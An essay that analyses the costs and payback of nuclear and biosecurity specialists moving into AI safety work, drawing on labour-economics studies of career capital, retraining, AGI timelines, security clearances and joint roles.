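A nuclear or biosecurity specialist who has tested her fit and expects to do more good in AI safety still loses something by moving. She produces little while she retrains, and some of her career capital is worth less in the new field. How much the move sets her back depends on what she gives up, how long retraining takes and how many years she has left to make up the loss.

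### What a specialist can take along

Specialists' technical knowledge carries over best to AI jobs that concern their old subject. A virologist can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus, and the US Department of Energy wants its nuclear experts to assess what models can reveal about weapons. The same knowledge is nearly useless in interpretability research.

Contacts matter more than newcomers may expect. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that doctoral applicants who change discipline face an admissions penalty, even though most are too young to have a reputation or network to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of that penalty. Applicants with such a referee may also be better prepared, so the effect of the letter itself may be smaller. Still, a specialist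 might gain more from one project with a respected AI researcher than from a course certificate.

A specialist's reputation transfers less well than her knowledge, because officials who trust her view of warheads have no particular reason to trust her view of language models. General skills such as writing, negotiating and running a team transfer best, and GovAI's list of the hardest roles to fill includes research managers and people who work with policymakers.

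A security clearance can quickly lose its value if the holder moves to a job that doesn't require one, and most jobs at AI policy non-profits probably don't. Someone who moves to a government AI post at the same clearance level can keep hers.

The table gives a rough judgment of how much of each kind of capital survives.

| Career capital | AI policy | Testing models for nuclear or biological dangers | Technical alignment research |
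|---|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Some | Most | Little |
| Clearance | Most in government, little outside | Most in government laboratories, little outside | Little |
| Contacts | Most, where the same officials handle both subjects | Some | Little |
| Reputation | Some | Most | Little |
| General skills | Most | Some | Some |

### What labour economists have measured

Economists estimate how much skill is specific to a job by looking at what happens to people who lose their jobs. Workers who resign usually have a better job to go to, so the most useful evidence comes from plant closures, where workers don't choose to leave. Derek Neal used this approach in 1995 and argued that much of what workers learn is useful mainly within their industry.

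Poletaev and Robinson (2008), in *Human Capital Specificity*, used an American government catalogue of occupations to score each job on four basic skills, then compared displaced workers' old and new jobs. Wage losses depended more on how much the mix of skills changed than on whether the worker had changed industry or occupation. In the American surveys of displaced workers from 1984 to 2010, people who found work in the same occupation lost about 5% of their wages on average. Those who changed occupation but used similar skills lost 9%, and those whose skills changed a lot lost 17%.

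Four skills are too few to separate a nuclear analyst from an AI policy analyst. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, used 19 tasks, including teaching, planning, repairing and negotiating. They took the tasks from German surveys of about 30,000 employees each, and the wages from the social security records of more than 100,000 workers between 1975 and 2001. The distance between two occupations, o and p, is:

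$$\text{distance}=1-\frac{\sum_j q_{jo}\,q_{jp}}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_{jo}^2\;\sum_j q_{jp}^2}}$$

Here q_jo is the share of workers in occupation o who perform task j. The distance is 0 when two occupations use the same mix of tasks and 1 when they have no tasks in common. The closest pair was paper processing and printing, and the furthest apart were banking and unskilled construction work.

In an earlier version of *How general is human capital?* (2010), Gathmann and Schönberg calculated that a graduate who loses a job after ten years in an occupation takes a wage loss of 12.3% if the new occupation is among the nearest tenth of moves, and 30.1% if it is among the furthest tenth. About 40% of graduates' wage growth over their first ten years came from skills tied to particular tasks, 46% from general experience, and 14% from skills useful only in one occupation. The published version raised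 the largest estimate of the task-skill share to 52%.

These results are fairly good news for a policy specialist. Nuclear and AI policy analysts both read, write, brief officials and negotiate, so the task distance between their jobs is small. The distance between diplomacy and machine-learning engineering is much greater.

But the estimates may be too low for nuclear and biosecurity specialists. The German data cover only West German men and leave out civil servants, a group that includes many nuclear experts. The calculation also ignores the loss of a job that happened to suit the worker well. And a list of tasks can't distinguish writing about missiles from writing about computer chips. *The Hedgehog's Curse*, a working paper on American and Norwegian workers, instead measures how far an occupation relies on one or a few kinds of knowledge. Displaced workers from more specialised occupations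 lost more of their earnings.

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics. It took substantial funding to induce a scientist to move to even a slightly different topic. Part of that cost may reflect attachment to the old topic. Myers also found that the extra cost might be more than repaid, because the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists.

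*Become a better you* (2021) is more encouraging. It found that physicists who changed their research topics more tended to gain more citations, though they didn't publish more papers. But the sample includes only people who went on to publish enough in the new field, so it leaves out those who failed. The doctoral study does include students who struggled, and it found that students who changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

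### What wages can and can't tell a specialist

A wage shows what an employer will pay, which may have little to do with the good someone does. A biosecurity expert who joins an AI company could double her salary and do less to prevent a catastrophe. A specialist can also lose the pay premium for a security clearance without losing any expertise. *Security Clearance Guide 2026*, from a recruitment site, puts that premium at $30,000 to $45,000 a year for mid-career staff with the highest access.

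Wage losses are more useful as a rough guide to how much of their productivity people keep after a move. The German figures suggest that a graduate keeps about 88% in a similar job and 70% in a distant one. If AI safety work is worth twice as much as her present work at equal productivity, she would do about 1.8 times as much good after moving to a similar job, or 1.4 times as much in a distant one. The factor of two has to come from comparing the fields, because wage data don't measure it.

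### The payback period

Let the specialist's present work be worth 1 unit a year. She retrains for r years, during which she produces p units a year, and afterwards she produces g. Her move breaks even after:

$$T=r+\frac{r\,(1-p)}{g-1}$$

A specialist who produces 1 unit a year in her current field loses 1.2 units if she spends eighteen months retraining and produces only 0.2 units a year during that time. If she then produces 1.6 units a year in AI, she gains 0.6 a year and makes up the loss in two more years, so she breaks even 3.5 years after leaving. If she produces only 1.2, breaking even takes 7.5 years. If she produces 1 or less, she never breaks even.

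| Route | Retraining | Output while retraining | Breaks even if g = 1.6 | Breaks even if g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy close to her old subject | 6 months | 0.5 | 11 months | 1.75 years |
| Testing AI models | 18 months | 0.2 | 3.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Technical research after a new degree | 4 years | 0.2 | 9.3 years | 20 years |

The retraining times are illustrative, but the routes differ so much that a specialist should choose a particular job before asking whether to enter AI. If she takes a policy job that uses her old subject, she gives up so little that even a modest gain can make up for it within two years.

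Crowding after she moves can make the move a net loss. The number of technical AI safety staff has grown by about 21% a year. With η = 0.5, that growth alone lowers the value of an additional worker by 9% a year. Work worth 1.6 today would be worth 1.39 when she finished 18 months of retraining, and less than 1 after about five years. By then she would have made up only half of the 1.2 units she lost. If the value of her old work stays the same, the move is worthwhile only if the value of AI work falls by less than about 6% a year.

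This estimate is probably too pessimistic for experienced people, since money is growing faster than staff and managers are scarce. Rising stakes would also offset some of the decline. A newcomer who would do much the same job as hundreds of other applicants is less protected from that decline.

### How many years are left

The calculation also needs an end date. A specialist's later years may add little if AI systems take over most of the work or if someone makes the decisive choices about AI before then. If AGI arrives between 2030 and 2035, which 80,000 Hours staff think is more likely than an earlier date, she has three to nine years to contribute before it does. People could still do useful work after AGI arrives, so this range is closer to a lower limit on her useful years.

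In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described three broad views of AI's future. In the "mirage" view, people have overestimated AI, and the main dangers are fraud, wasted money and premature use. In the "normal technology" view, AI is like electricity, which took a long time to spread through institutions. In the "autonomous power" view, today's systems may lead to ones that escape human control. A specialist who accepts the mirage view has little reason to move, because her AI work would probably be worth less than her current work. One who thinks AI is a normal technology has decades to make up for what she loses by moving, but may gain only a little each year.

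The table shows the total gain or loss from a move that requires 18 months of retraining, measured in years of her present work. In the last column, AI work becomes more valuable as the deadline approaches.

| Years in which her work still counts | AI work worth 1.2 | AI work worth 1.6 | AI work worth 1.6 at ten years, and more if time is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.1 | −0.9 | +2.3 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −0.3 | +5.3 |
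| 5 | −0.5 | +0.9 | +6.5 |
| 10 | +0.5 | +3.9 | +3.9 |
| 20 | +2.5 | +9.9 | −4.9 |

Short timelines make AI work more urgent, although they seem to count against retraining in the two middle columns. Under logarithmic returns, if the field works at a constant rate, halving the time until the deadline halves the total work done by then and doubles the value of her contribution. AI work worth 1.6 with ten years to go would be worth 3.2 with five.

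The case for moving is then strongest when about five years remain. It disappears if the deadline comes only slightly after she finishes retraining, or if it is more than about 15 years away, because AI work spread over that long is worth less than her nuclear work. This assumes the danger is equally large whenever the deadline falls. The case at 20 years is even weaker for someone who thinks slow progress makes AI safer, and the middle columns suit someone who expects the danger to last for many decades.

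### Whether she can go back

A specialist gives up less by moving into AI if she can return to her old field. A long absence can make that harder if her old job requires a security clearance. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, newer American rules let someone return after a new questionnaire and fingerprints if these raise no concerns and she has been away for less than 36 months (previously 24). After a longer absence she would need a new investigation, and a Top Secret clearance typically takes six months to a year, according to *Security Clearance Guide 2026*.

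Under the main example, the specialist breaks even after 42 months, six months after the easy route back closes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear sites, is stricter. Its *Reinstatement of access authorization* allows reinstatement only within 24 months and only for someone who has stayed with the same employer, so anyone who resigns to work on AI has to start the process again.

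Programmes can also close. A vaccine researcher who left one of the mRNA projects that the US health department wound down in 2025 can't return to it, even with good contacts. But if the project would have closed even had she stayed, she should compare AI with the work she would have found next.

If a specialist can't return to her old field, waiting before she moves into AI can be better than moving now. For example, she might have ten working years left and think a year of AI work is equally likely to be worth 1.6 years of her current work or, because of crowding, 0.8. If she moves now, she gains the equivalent of 3.9 years of her current work in the good case and loses 2.9 in the bad one, an average gain of 0.5. If she waits a year, finds out which case is true and moves only in the good one, her average gain is about 1.65.

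She could also move now, find out after a year, and return immediately to her old job if the result is bad. The average gain is then 1.55, about one unit more than if she couldn't return, so the option to return is worth roughly a year of her present work.

Waiting helps the specialist only if she learns something in the meantime. The size of Anthropic's staff donations to AI safety should become clearer after spring 2027, and the collapse of FTX is a reason not to rely on money before it arrives. Waiting also sacrifices more when time is short. With five years left, and AI work equally likely to be worth 3.2 or 0.8, moving at once gains 2.3 on average, compared with 2.15 for waiting a year.

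### What her old field loses

The payback formula values her present work at 1 unit a year, but her field may lose more or less than that when she leaves. If an unemployed specialist takes her post and does the job 70% as well, the field loses only 0.3 units a year. With her AI work valued at 1.6, the move then breaks even almost as soon as she finishes retraining. This could happen in private nuclear work, where funded posts seem scarcer than qualified people.

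If nobody can replace her, the field may lose more than her own output. She may be the only person who can train younger analysts, or the only one officials on both sides of a dispute will talk to. If the field loses 1.5 units a year when she leaves, the same move takes 21 years to break even. Private funders support so few nuclear specialists that some of them are probably irreplaceable. Their value is easy to miss in quiet years, as the history of the Nunn–Lugar programme suggests, so an expert may leave shortly before the few months when her work would have mattered most.

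She can check by asking her employer who would replace her, how long hiring that person would take, and which projects would stop. An employer who wants to keep her has a reason to exaggerate, so the names of possible successors are better evidence than a general claim that she is irreplaceable. The same questions apply to the AI post. If the next candidate there would do nearly as well, her move adds much less than 1.6.

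### Part-time and joint roles

Many specialists can work on AI without leaving their field. Yong-Bee Lim, FAS's associate director for global risk, led its study of how AI affects nuclear, biological and other risks, with help from the organisation's nuclear and AI teams. The study recommends that government agencies have their own technical experts, so that they needn't rely on companies' assurances, and that AI in systems close to nuclear weapons be independently reviewed. People who know how those systems work would be well placed to do this work.

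The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. NTI's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a working group that its biosecurity programme set up with Concordia AI, with technical advice from SecureBio. The group brings together organisations from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that test what AI models can do in biology. A biosecurity expert who joins this kind of work keeps her contacts and reputation and learns how AI evaluations are done.

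A joint role needs little retraining, so the specialist makes up for lost output sooner. If she can produce 1.3 units a year in one straight away, that beats retraining for 18 months for a job where she would produce 1.6, unless she has more than seven years left. She can also keep her security clearance if her employer still needs her to hold one.

A part-time trial takes even less away from her current work. If she spends one day a week on AI for a year, at 0.2 of her normal productivity, she loses 0.16 units and completes a fifth of a year's retraining. In the example where AI work is worth either 1.6 or 0.8, her average gain is 1.63 if the trial reveals which is true, almost the same as if she had learned the answer without giving up any work. FAS's part-time AI policy fellowship could serve as such a trial, though most applicants will need another route.

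A nuclear or biosecurity group with no money for AI work can't offer a specialist a joint role, but a donor could fund one. If a full-time specialist costs $300,000 a year, $150,000 would pay for half her time. She could then work on AI for half the week while keeping her post, her clearance and her younger colleagues.
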